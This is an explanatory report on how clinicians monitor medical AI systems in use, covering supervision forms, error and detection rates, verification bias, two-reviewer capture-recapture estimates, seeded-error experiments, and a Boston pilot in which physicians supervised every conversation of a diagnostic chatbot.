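# Clinicians' monitoring of medical AI in use as a source of safety indicators

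## What does it mean for clinicians to monitor an AI system in use?

In expert monitoring of clinical AI, doctors, nurses or other qualified clinicians check what an AI system does with real patients. They may watch it while it works, approve its output before it takes effect, or review a sample of its work afterwards. Hospitals do this to protect patients, but the checking also leaves a record of what the clinicians stopped or corrected and, with some extra work, of what they missed. A hospital or regulator can try to use that record to measure how safe the system is.

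Testing before launch leaves a good deal open. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, went through the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had an evaluation on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Performance can also drop when a system moves to new hospitals. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cite a COVID-19 diagnostic system that scored above 0.95 on public datasets and about 0.70 once several hospitals used it. (The scale is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve: 1 means that the system separates sick from healthy patients perfectly, 0.5 that it does no better than guessing.)

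### The systems

Five kinds of clinical AI matter here. The shares in the table come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 American Hospital Association survey. Overall, 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI.

| Kind of system | Everyday example | US hospitals reporting such a use, 2025 |
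|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A program reads a patient's vital signs and blood results and alerts a nurse to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 70% |
| Image reader | Software marks a possible blood clot on a chest scan and moves the scan up the radiologist's list | 55% |
| Treatment recommender | A program suggests a drug or a dose to the doctor | 41% |
| Drafting tool | Software listens to a visit and writes the note for the doctor to sign | 73% |
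| Conversational agent | A chatbot asks a patient about symptoms before an appointment | 32% |

The survey did not ask what the chatbots talk about, so the 32% may include some that only answer questions about opening hours.

These systems differ greatly in how much a clinician can check. A doctor can compare a drafted note with the visit she just had. A risk score gives her a number and perhaps a few reasons for it, and when the score misses a patient, she usually sees no alert to disagree with.

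### Three forms of monitoring

In **live supervision**, a clinician watches the AI as it works and can stop it. With a conversational agent, the clinician follows the exchange with the patient and interrupts when, for example, the patient mentions chest pain and the agent carries on with its list of questions. The interruption is a safety stop if the hospital set the criteria for it beforehand. The supervisor can catch problems within seconds, but she must judge them just as quickly and cannot take back what the agent has already told the patient. Omissions are hard to spot because the agent may still ask the missing question later. Live supervision also occupies a clinician for the whole conversation, so it is expensive to sustain.

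In **review before release**, a clinician must approve or edit each AI output before it takes effect. She sees a finished draft, can compare it with the patient's chart, and can edit or reject it. A risk score or treatment recommendation works in nearly the same way, because it changes care only if a clinician acts on it. A clinician's decision not to follow it is called an override.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, help to mark where this form of monitoring ends. They sort clinical AI into five levels of autonomy, from supplying information to managing care adaptively. At the middle level, "human-confirmed execution", software prepares a ready-to-run order, and a person must give explicit, informed authorization for that particular case before it goes out. At the next level, the software may act within set bounds without anyone approving the individual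 case, though the hospital can still watch it live or audit it afterwards.

Whether clinicians' review is informed matters a great deal. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI note-writing, warns against confusing formal responsibility for a note with effective control over it. Clinicians have to notice omissions and shifts of emphasis that the text may not reveal. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues more generally that a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians cannot reliably detect the errors, have no time to question the outputs, or face too many of them. Clicking "approve" is therefore weak evidence that a clinician reviewed the output.

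In a **sampled audit**, clinicians check a chosen share of outputs after they have taken effect. Auditors have time to look up what happened to the patient next and to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They are too late to prevent an error, but they can correct the record or call the patient back, and change the system for later patients. They can repair only the errors they find, and if they check 10% of outputs and recognise 80% of the wrong ones among them, they will find 8% of all the wrong outputs. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore suggests that an audit may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand.

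A hospital can combine these forms, or move from one to another as it gains experience with a system. Pilots in Boston and Utah began with strict monitoring, in which physicians checked everything that an AI did with patients.

### The four outcomes of a check

An AI output is either right or wrong in a way that matters clinically, and the clinician either accepts it or rejects it, where rejecting includes changing its substance. That gives four possible outcomes, and three rates describe how often each occurs:

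- The AI error rate, *p*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong.
- The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician catches.
- The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the clinician rejects or changes for the worse.

Take 1,000 outputs and suppose that *p* is 5%, *d* is 80% and *f* is 2%. These are invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic.

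| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects or changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI output is wrong** | 10 missed errors, *p*(1 − *d*) | 40 caught errors, *pd* | 50 |
| **AI output is right** | 931 correct outputs used, (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) | 19 false rejections, (1 − *p*)*f* | 950 |
| **Total** | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

The top left cell should worry a hospital most. Its share of all outputs, *p*(1 − *d*), is the residual error rate, which here is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The clinician's review therefore reduces errors from one in 20 outputs to one in 100, assuming that a clinician who catches an error also corrects it. False rejections also matter, because some of them will make a patient's care worse. Although *f* is small, correct outputs are so common that false rejections outnumber missed errors by almost two to one.

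Because the residual error rate is a product, a more accurate AI does not guarantee a safer pair. Suppose the developer releases a new version that is wrong only 2% of the time, and the clinicians find so little to correct that they begin to skim, so *d* falls from 80% to 40%. The residual error rate is now 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2%. The AI makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but slightly more of them get past the clinicians. To keep the residual error rate from rising, the clinicians would have to catch at least half of the AI's errors. Whether they would is a question for experiments, but automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence, is a well-known hazard of this kind of work and a reason for concern.

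The same example shows how counting rejections can mislead anyone who uses it to measure safety. Clinicians rejected 59 of every 1,000 outputs from the old version. They reject about 28 per 1,000 from the new one, of which eight are real errors and some 20 are correct outputs. A manager who watched only the number of rejections would see it fall by half and might well report an improvement.

Ordinary records contain only the column totals. A hospital's software can log that clinicians accepted 941 outputs and rejected 59, but to divide the 941 into correct outputs and missed errors, someone has to establish independently which outputs were wrong. An audit of notes that doctors have already reviewed and signed estimates the residual error rate, whereas an audit of a system that acts without review estimates *p*. Both results may be called the "error rate", and comparing them directly would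 make the AI in the reviewed system look more accurate than it is.

### Safety indicators, errors and harms

A safety indicator is a defined quantity, measured repeatedly, that is meant to show whether a system is becoming more or less safe. A count such as "doctors corrected 40 drafts" becomes an indicator when the hospital defines what counts as a correction, divides by the number of drafts that doctors reviewed, and repeats the measurement the same way every month. Safety stops per 1,000 conversations would be another example.

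Published proposals mix several kinds of measures. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* sets out a scheme for the monitoring that the European Union's AI law requires after a product reaches the market. It lists false positives, false negatives, late diagnoses, adverse effects and how often physicians override the algorithm. The override rate describes how clinicians respond, while the other measures describe the AI or the patient. As the example above suggests, the override rate can change because the AI changed or because the clinicians did.

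*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system may stay accurate overall while it gets worse in one hospital, in one group of patients or on one generation of devices. An indicator that pools results across hospitals, patient groups and devices may barely show the decline.

It also matters which event an indicator counts. Suppose a drafting tool writes "no known allergies" in the note of a patient who is allergic to penicillin. That is an error, whatever happens next. If the doctor corrects the line before she signs the note, it is a near miss, meaning an error that could have hurt the patient but that someone caught in time. If she signs the note, another doctor relies on it to prescribe penicillin and the patient has a reaction, the error has caused harm. Between a near miss and a harm is the common case where the false line stays in the record for years but nobody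 prescribes the drug.

In the fourfold table, near misses come from the 40 caught errors, not all of which were dangerous. Harms can come from the ten missed errors and from the 19 correct outputs that clinicians rejected. How many of these cause harm depends on later steps, such as whether a pharmacist checks the prescription. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* sensibly lists overrides, near misses and adverse events as separate things to track after launch. A rise in near misses is particularly hard to interpret because it may mean that the AI has become worse or that clinicians have become more alert, and these call for opposite responses.

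### How many hospitals monitor

The best national figures come from the United States and concern predictive AI, meaning models that classify patients or give them a risk score. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of hospitals that used such models in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least a few of them after implementation, and 58% did so for all or most of them. 18% of respondents did not know, which leaves about 3% that answered "none".

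Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but counted a wider group of hospitals, including those whose models run outside the electronic health record. They found that 53% reported monitoring most or all of their models. By either count, somewhat more than half of the hospitals with predictive models said they monitored most of them.

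Resources seem to make a large difference to how much hospitals monitor their models. Chang and colleagues found that 62% of hospitals in a larger system monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals.

These figures are limited evidence of expert monitoring. Respondents, typically chief information officers, reported what share of their hospital's models had gone through "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" with local data, and about half of the hospitals responded. A model would count if a data analyst compared last year's risk scores with what happened to the patients, even if no clinician ever looked at an output. The question also did not cover drafting tools or chatbots, where reading individual outputs matters most.

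Little research has been published on monitoring in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after its development, found by searching four databases up to February 2026. Only some of the 18 monitored a system in live use, and that evidence came mostly from high-income settings and disproportionately from radiology. The rest covered methods, governance, robustness before launch, or trial runs that did not affect care.

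In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a companion survey of 25 existing reviews, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found that the literature consistently recommends monitoring but is much less settled on how to do it, including what level of an indicator should trigger action and what the action should be. Many of the reviews may draw on the same underlying papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The search for primary studies also left out hospitals' internal reports and vendors' documents, where much routine monitoring would appear if it exists.

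In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarised a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all of the projects had involved clinicians in development and early testing. Yesil's short news summary does not name the review, and its headline overstates the finding, because a study may not mention oversight that the hospital has, especially if the study ended soon after launch.

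Still, zero out of 12 is compatible with the 79% in the American survey, because the two figures measure different things. A hospital can track a model's accuracy every quarter without having a standing arrangement for clinicians to check its outputs and report what they find. A small amount of evidence from Britain is consistent with this. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist for National Health Service providers to two AI deployments. When the systems went live, data protection and procurement were relatively complete, but monitoring plans and rules for when to stop were among the less complete parts.

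## How can researchers tell whether a clinician caught an AI error?

A clinician who catches an AI error leaves a trace in the record, such as a rejected recommendation or a corrected sentence. Researchers can't tell from the record alone whether an output she left unchanged was correct or contained an error she missed.

Suppose that, in the invented example of 1,000 outputs, a panel of experts checks only the 59 that clinicians rejected and finds 40 real errors and 19 false rejections. The panel knows only about the errors that clinicians caught, so *d* appears to be 40 out of 40. The only correct outputs it knows about are those that clinicians rejected, so *f* appears to be 19 out of 19. Both figures are meaningless because the panel checked none of the outputs that clinicians accepted.

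Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this problem verification bias. It arises when only some patients, usually those with a positive result, get the definitive test. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer. Doctors often send only the patients who test positive for a colonoscopy, so cancers in patients who test negative go undetected. Pooled studies with this flaw estimated the test's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) at 70%, compared with 36% in studies without it. In expert monitoring, the clinician's rejection corresponds to a positive test result, and *d* is the clinician's sensitivity.

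A subtler form of the bias arises when researchers check every case but judge accepted and rejected outputs by different standards. For example, a hospital might send rejected outputs to a panel but count an accepted output as wrong only if the patient comes back with a complaint. It would then count many of the errors that clinicians missed as correct outputs.

The usual remedy is to check a random sample of the accepted outputs too. If the panel in the example checks 100 of the 941, it will find one missed error on average. Finding one implies about nine in total and a detection rate of 81%, close to the true 80%. But finding two lowers the estimate to 68%, and about one time in three the sample contains none, so *d* again appears to be 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) uses simulations to show that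 statistical corrections for this partial checking fail when there are few false negatives, which here are the missed errors. The detection rate is therefore harder to measure when clinicians catch more of the errors.

Researchers have several other ways to get at the missing cell of the table.

| Method | What researchers record | Which rates it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's form | Errors that the clinician noticed | None without an independent check |
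| AI draft against signed version | Every change to the AI's text | None without an independent check |
| Incident reports | Events that someone chose to report | None |
| Seeded errors | Whether the clinician rejects a known error | *d*, and *f* from the correct outputs |
| Decision before and after AI advice | The clinician's first and final answers | *d* and *f*, if the right answer is known |
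| Eye tracking | Where the clinician looks, and for how long | None on its own |
| Blinded second review | Errors that independent experts find | *p*, *d* and *f* |
| Chart review after follow-up | What happened to the patient later | *p*, *d* and *f*, where later events settle the matter |
| Interviews and observation | What clinicians say and do | None, but they help to explain the rates |

### Forms, edits and incident reports

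The easiest evidence to collect comes from clinicians' everyday work. A clinician can fill in a form about each AI output, using error types fixed in advance so that everyone counts the same things. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes such a form from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used a note-drafting tool. The physicians marked whether a draft misused something said in the visit, left something out, made something up or showed bias, and rated the possible harm of each error from 0 to 5. The form took a median of 38 seconds to complete.

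The physicians reported an omission in 18% of the drafts and an invented statement in 11.5%. These are rates of noticed errors rather than estimates of *p*, because each physician rated drafts from her own visits and nobody checked what she had overlooked. Such a count can still be close to the true number of errors if false alarms offset the missed ones. In the hypothetical example, clinicians would report 59 problems when there are 50 errors, because they miss ten errors and raise 19 false alarms.

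The sample of rated drafts may also be biased. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts, and most completed fewer than the 20 forms requested. If they skipped the form on their busiest days, the sample leaves out the drafts they probably read least carefully. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* avoids this by asking the treating physician to complete a form for every AI-written discharge document, with seven types of error defined beforehand. The forms will still omit any errors the physician doesn't notice.

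Researchers can compare the AI's draft with the version the clinician signed, which takes none of the clinician's time and can cover every note. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* A program aligned each draft with its signed version word by word and marked 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The researchers grouped these into 713 edited passages, and eight coders classified what had changed in each. The coders agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.568 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

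An edit doesn't prove that a clinician caught an error, because edits can also introduce mistakes. In the team's examples, one clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg, and another added that it had been a pleasure to see the patient. The coders put these edits in different categories, but nobody checked whether the drafts or the edits were correct. The team also sampled only notes with at least one edit, which left out drafts that clinicians signed unchanged, perhaps without reading them.

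Physicians' editing habits also vary widely. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in how well the AI performed for each physician are unlikely to explain all of that 36-fold gap.

Researchers can learn more from comparing the AI's draft with the final note if they also have a transcript. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, kept the transcript of each conversation or dictation, the draft and the final note for 248 visits to a Melbourne hospital. Doctors made 872 additions to the drafts. About 83% of these were already in the transcript, so the AI had the information but left it out. The rest must have come from elsewhere, such as a test result or the doctor's own reasoning, and the AI could hardly have included them. A program matched additions to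 the transcript by meaning, so some matches may be wrong. The authors' listed affiliations include the software's supplier. The researchers did not judge whether errors remained in the final notes.

Any comparison between versions is weakest at detecting omissions that nobody repairs. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* warns that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. *For the record*, a review of AI note-writing in dentistry and wider healthcare, says that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

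Calculating a detection rate from edits requires someone to judge the draft and the signed version by the same standard. The detection rate *d* is then 1 − (residual error rate / *p*). *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of notes made with speech recognition. That implies a detection rate of about 88%, if both percentages count the same thing and the reviewers added no new errors.

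Incident reports cover only what someone noticed, thought serious and took the time to write down. They can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to put on a form. But nobody knows how many errors went unreported, so a small number of reports is poor evidence that errors were rare. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies and found that only three reported errors or malfunctions, mostly incidental ones such as software glitches. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

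Staff may also have reasons not to report AI errors. Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute that draws on focus groups with nurses, that hospitals often expect nurses to use AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Nurses who suspect they will be held responsible may well not file a report.

### Errors that researchers plant

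In a seeded-error study, researchers mix known errors with correct outputs and count how many of each the clinician rejects. Because they know which outputs are wrong, they can calculate *d* directly from the errors and *f* from the correct outputs. They cannot estimate *p* this way, because they chose it themselves.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) planted AI errors at a rising rate. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

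The last ten sounds give the cleanest measure of *d*. Every AI recommendation was wrong and only two answers were possible, so a correct answer always meant that the participant had rejected an error. Participants answered correctly 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing that ignored the AI.

The first ten sounds show why *f* matters too. Participants got 81% right, but would have got 90% right by always following the AI. Whatever *d* was in that block, they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations. Participants could reject single errors without noticing that the system was failing. Only 12.5% mentioned its declining reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes.

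Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Recording both answers lets researchers distinguish a doctor whom the AI misled from one who would have made the same mistake alone. This group's final answers became significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but their first answers did not, so tiredness or harder sounds probably don't explain the decline.

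But asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's changes the task. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who answered first rejected 52% of the wrong recommendations on the last ten sounds, while those who saw the AI's answer straight away rejected 65%. The researchers had expected answering first to help participants resist wrong advice. A detection rate from a before-and-after design may therefore not hold in a clinic where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

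Clinicians can use a simpler version of the same idea in everyday practice. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, suggests that they write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's. Comparing the two reveals omissions they would miss in routine review. This works better for estimating *p* than *d*, because a clinician who has just written her own note is unusually well prepared to check the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes periodic audits of how clinicians perform without AI, which would also supply a baseline.

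The result of a seeded-error study depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability. A note that puts a fracture in the wrong leg is easier to catch than one with a plausible dose that is slightly too high, so a study that plants mostly obvious errors will produce an inflated *d*. Researchers can instead plant real errors from the AI's past outputs, but they can use only errors that somebody found, so the hardest ones to detect will again be missing.

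The frequency of errors matters as well as their difficulty. In the heart-sound experiment the AI was wrong at least one time in ten, and a clinician who sees one error in 200 outputs may be less alert. Planting errors at a realistic rate in real care would solve this problem, but it is much less safe than simulation because researchers would need a reliable way to withdraw each error before it affected a patient.

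In a seeded-error study, eye tracking can help researchers distinguish errors that the clinician never looked at from errors that she looked at and accepted. A camera records where she looks and for how long. If she never looked at the error, the remedy might be a better screen layout, whereas if she looked at it and accepted it, she might need a better explanation. Researchers have used eye tracking with doctors treating simulated patients with sepsis. The method cannot show what the clinician was thinking, so a long look at a wrong dose may mean that she was suspicious or only that she reads slowly.

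### A second reviewer

For real outputs, the most widely applicable method is blinded second review. Independent experts check the same outputs without knowing what the first clinician decided, because knowing might bias them towards agreeing with her. Their judgement serves as the reference standard for estimating all three rates. But experts disagree with one another, were not in the room with the patient, and miss errors too.

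A researcher can estimate how many errors both reviewers missed from the overlap between their lists. Suppose that Dr A, who monitored the AI, found 20 errors in a batch of outputs. Dr B, who reviewed the same batch blind, found 18, and 12 errors are on both lists. Dr B's list then works as a test of Dr A: she caught 12 of its 18 errors, or two-thirds. If she caught two-thirds of all the errors, her 20 must be two-thirds of 30. In general,

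estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) / shared errors = 20 × 18 / 12 = 30.

Together the two doctors found 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different errors, leaving about four of the estimated 30 that neither found. Dr A's estimated detection rate is 20/30, or 67%, and Dr B's is 18/30, or 60%.

The method comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a version of the formula that reduces bias in small samples, along with a margin of error. For Dr A and Dr B, it gives an estimated total of 29.7 errors, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 35. The doctors have already found 26, so both may have missed between zero and nine.

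That interval allows only for chance. The formula also assumes that Dr B is as likely to find an error that Dr A missed as one that Dr A caught. Suppose the batch contained ten more errors, all too subtle for either doctor to see. The counts would still be 20, 18 and 12, so the estimate would still be 30. But the true total would be 40, the number of errors missed by both doctors would be 14 instead of four, and Dr A's real detection rate would be 50%.

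*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that an estimate of total cases from two sources is too low when cases in one source are more likely than others to appear in the second. The review suggests that this happens with French hospital data, because the doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report it elsewhere. Similarly, two reviewers with the same training and the same incomplete chart probably miss some of the same errors. Even experts can overlook this kind of dependence. In experiments by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists wrongly treated their own information and the AI's predictions as independent.

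*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a formula that gives a lower bound, because doctors were expected to be less likely to test for and report mild cases of whooping cough. It is likewise sensible to read the result for Dr A and Dr B as "at least 30". The French review recommends at least three sources, because a third makes it possible to check whether the other two overlap too much. For AI errors, a pharmacist might be more useful as the third source than another doctor from the same department.

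The estimate can also be too high. If three entries on each list are not really errors, and none of these is shared, the correct calculation is 17 × 15 / 12, or about 21. Someone therefore has to confirm the listed errors before researchers can rely on the figure of "at least 30". The formula will also give an inflated total if the reviewers look for different things. For example, if Dr A concentrates on doses and Dr B on diagnoses, their lists will barely overlap.

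### What happened to the patient

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so researchers sometimes wait to see what happens to the patient. They check the chart for later biopsies, test results or return visits, then mark the AI's output and the clinician's decision as right or wrong.

This works best when every patient gets the same follow-up, which is rare. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a well-known study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers took the absence of signs during follow-up as evidence that there was no clot, but a small clot can dissolve without causing signs.

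Treatment makes outcomes even harder to interpret. If an AI recommends no antibiotic but the doctor gives one and the patient recovers, nobody can tell from the recovery whether the AI was wrong. Hindsight is also a problem, because a reviewer who knows that a patient turned out to have cancer will find the shadow on the old scan more obvious than it was. The chart may also contain the error the researcher is looking for, so a reviewer who takes the signed note as the truth will count a false "no known allergies" as correct.

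### Watching clinicians and asking them

None of this reveals much about what clinicians do between seeing an AI's output and accepting it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines this step through ten months and more than 500 hours of fieldwork in three radiology departments of a large American teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. The researchers studied 40 radiologists, took detailed notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, some made without AI, and held 33 interviews, 21 of which were informal conversations during work or short breaks.

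Each department had its own AI tool. One marked possible nodules on chest scans, one marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and one estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. Radiologists formed their own opinion first and then opened the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed.

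The chest radiologists investigated these disagreements by zooming in on the spot, changing the contrast, scrolling through the neighbouring images and comparing earlier scans. In one case, the AI had marked three areas that the radiologist had not flagged. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. Each typically evaluated over 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes per case, and after years of experience they expected false alarms. The radiologists who assessed bone age went back to the same X-ray and the same textbook pictures, found nothing to explain the AI's figure, and rarely changed their minds.

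All of these radiologists opened the AI's result, so a log of clicks would have shown equal use in the three departments. In a log of overrides, a rejection after careful study of the tissue would have looked the same as one after a glance. This is the best reason to put observers in a clinic before trusting its logs.

Lebovitz and colleagues could not estimate *d* because they had no long-term follow-up to show who was right. In one case, a radiologist was worried about an area on a mammogram that the AI had not marked. A colleague looked at new images a week later and judged the area benign, which fits the AI's result, but only the patient's later health could confirm this. The hospital was well resourced, with leading specialists, and its tools are now old. Other hospitals probably have both careful and cursory checking too, but the proportions may be quite different.

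Interviews are quicker than observation, and they reveal habits that an observer cannot see. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand. The radiologists used AI for chest X-rays every day and read about 31 of them daily. One radiologist said that when the AI flagged something she had not seen, she rechecked that spot. Another said she and her colleagues had learned which findings the AI often got wrong and rechecked them.

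The interviews lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and nobody compared the radiologists' answers with what they did at work. The American breast radiologists could also have said truthfully that they looked at the spots the AI marked, but an interview would not have shown how carefully they looked.

Some researchers study what clinicians write in online forums, where they may be franker than with an interviewer. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, one clinician reports still reviewing every AI-written note, correcting mistakes and adding missing details. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* recounts a post by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the medicines but not the reasons for an unusual combination of painkillers. Because the recipient noticed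 the omission, the sending hospital's log would not record it. However, people who post about AI are not a random sample, and nobody can verify their accounts.

### Observed clinicians and simulated patients

People tend to take more care when they know that someone is studying them. A physician who expects to fill in a form about a draft may read it more closely than usual and so catch more errors during the study than after it. Observation by outsiders has the same effect, although it casts more doubt on some findings than on others. The breast radiologists dismissed the AI's marks even with a researcher in the room, so they were probably not more thorough when alone. It is easier to doubt that the chest radiologists were as diligent when unobserved, particularly because trainees were often watching them.

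Detection rates measured in simulations are harder to apply to real clinics than measurements of time. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated primary care visits because they offer a realistic setting with little risk to patients. These visits worked well for measuring the time clinicians spent on documentation, which was 11% of the visit with AI and 36% without it. But participants in the heart-sound experiment had no patient to examine and no vital signs to check, either of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation. They also worked in a quiet room without a queue of patients, and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

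Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make monitoring harder in practice, and they are probably right. Still, a simulated detection rate is not a reliable upper or lower limit on the real rate. Routine records can at least show whether behaviour changes when a study ends. If physicians sign a much larger share of drafts unedited in the week after the observers leave, the detection rate measured during the study was probably too high.

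## What did physicians find when they checked everything an AI did with patients?

In two recent pilots with real patients, physicians checked every case. In Boston, they watched a Google chatbot interview 100 people with upcoming doctor's appointments. In Utah, they reviewed each prescription renewal that a company's AI proposed before it went to a pharmacy. The published results include no reports of serious harm from either pilot. But physicians can miss errors even when they check every case, and neither pilot measured how many they missed.

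### A chatbot in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's medical history and suggests diagnoses. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice that has about 40,000 patients. People who had booked an urgent care visit chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers so they could correct mistakes, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The research team then sent the doctor the transcript and a summary.

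A physician supervised every chat live. The patient shared their screen on a video call, and one of seven board-certified internists followed the conversation with her camera and microphone off. The supervisors had been through safety training and had instructions to interrupt if any of four criteria applied:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
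- the patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation;
- the patient explicitly asked to stop.

The criterion about clinical harm leaves the most to the supervisor's judgement. The researchers deliberately kept the criteria flexible so that many kinds of situation could count. This is sensible for protecting patients, but two supervisors might treat the same mistake differently, so the number of stops depends partly on who was supervising.

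A supervisor could also wait until the chat ended to correct a mistake. She then spoke with the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any errors or invented statements she had noticed. Afterwards, she filled in a short form about whether she had interrupted the chat and why. The debrief probably made patients safer, but it probably also reduced the number of stops, since she had little reason to interrupt the chat for an error that could wait ten minutes.

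The team began with ten patients, then paused recruitment as planned while hospital staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to see whether the supervision was working. The team then recruited the other 90 patients without changing the protocol.

### No stops and three remarks

The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 conversations. Three times, they commented to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had said the date of a patient's operation was in the future when it was in the past.

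The wrong date is clearly an AI error. The other two remarks look more like responses to omissions, because AMIE could perhaps have asked the question or given the advice itself. A more cautious supervisor might have judged a possible emergency to be a "potential for clinical harm" and stopped the chat. The intervention rate for these 100 conversations is zero or 3%, depending on whether a hospital counts stops or remarks.

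Of the 114 patients who began the process with AMIE, 14 are not among the 100 counted. Seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and system failures ended the study for five more. The other two raised subjects that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the patient's chart didn't match what the patient wanted to discuss.

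None of these 14 counts as a safety stop, and nothing suggests the researchers hid one among them. Still, the last two patients are a useful warning. The researchers had excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them, but a patient raised one anyway. A hospital using such a system every day would want to count these cases, even if nobody came to harm.

After 50 of the 100 conversations, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because limited computing capacity was causing long delays. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of performance. They may well be right, but the supervisors' log is only weak evidence for this. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, and with only about 50 conversations for each model, the upper limit is nearer 6%.

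### What might the supervisors have missed?

The study gives no detection rate for the supervisors because nobody independently listed the errors in the 100 transcripts and compared them with what the supervisors had noticed. Several other checks on AMIE in the study give some idea of what a count of stops leaves out.

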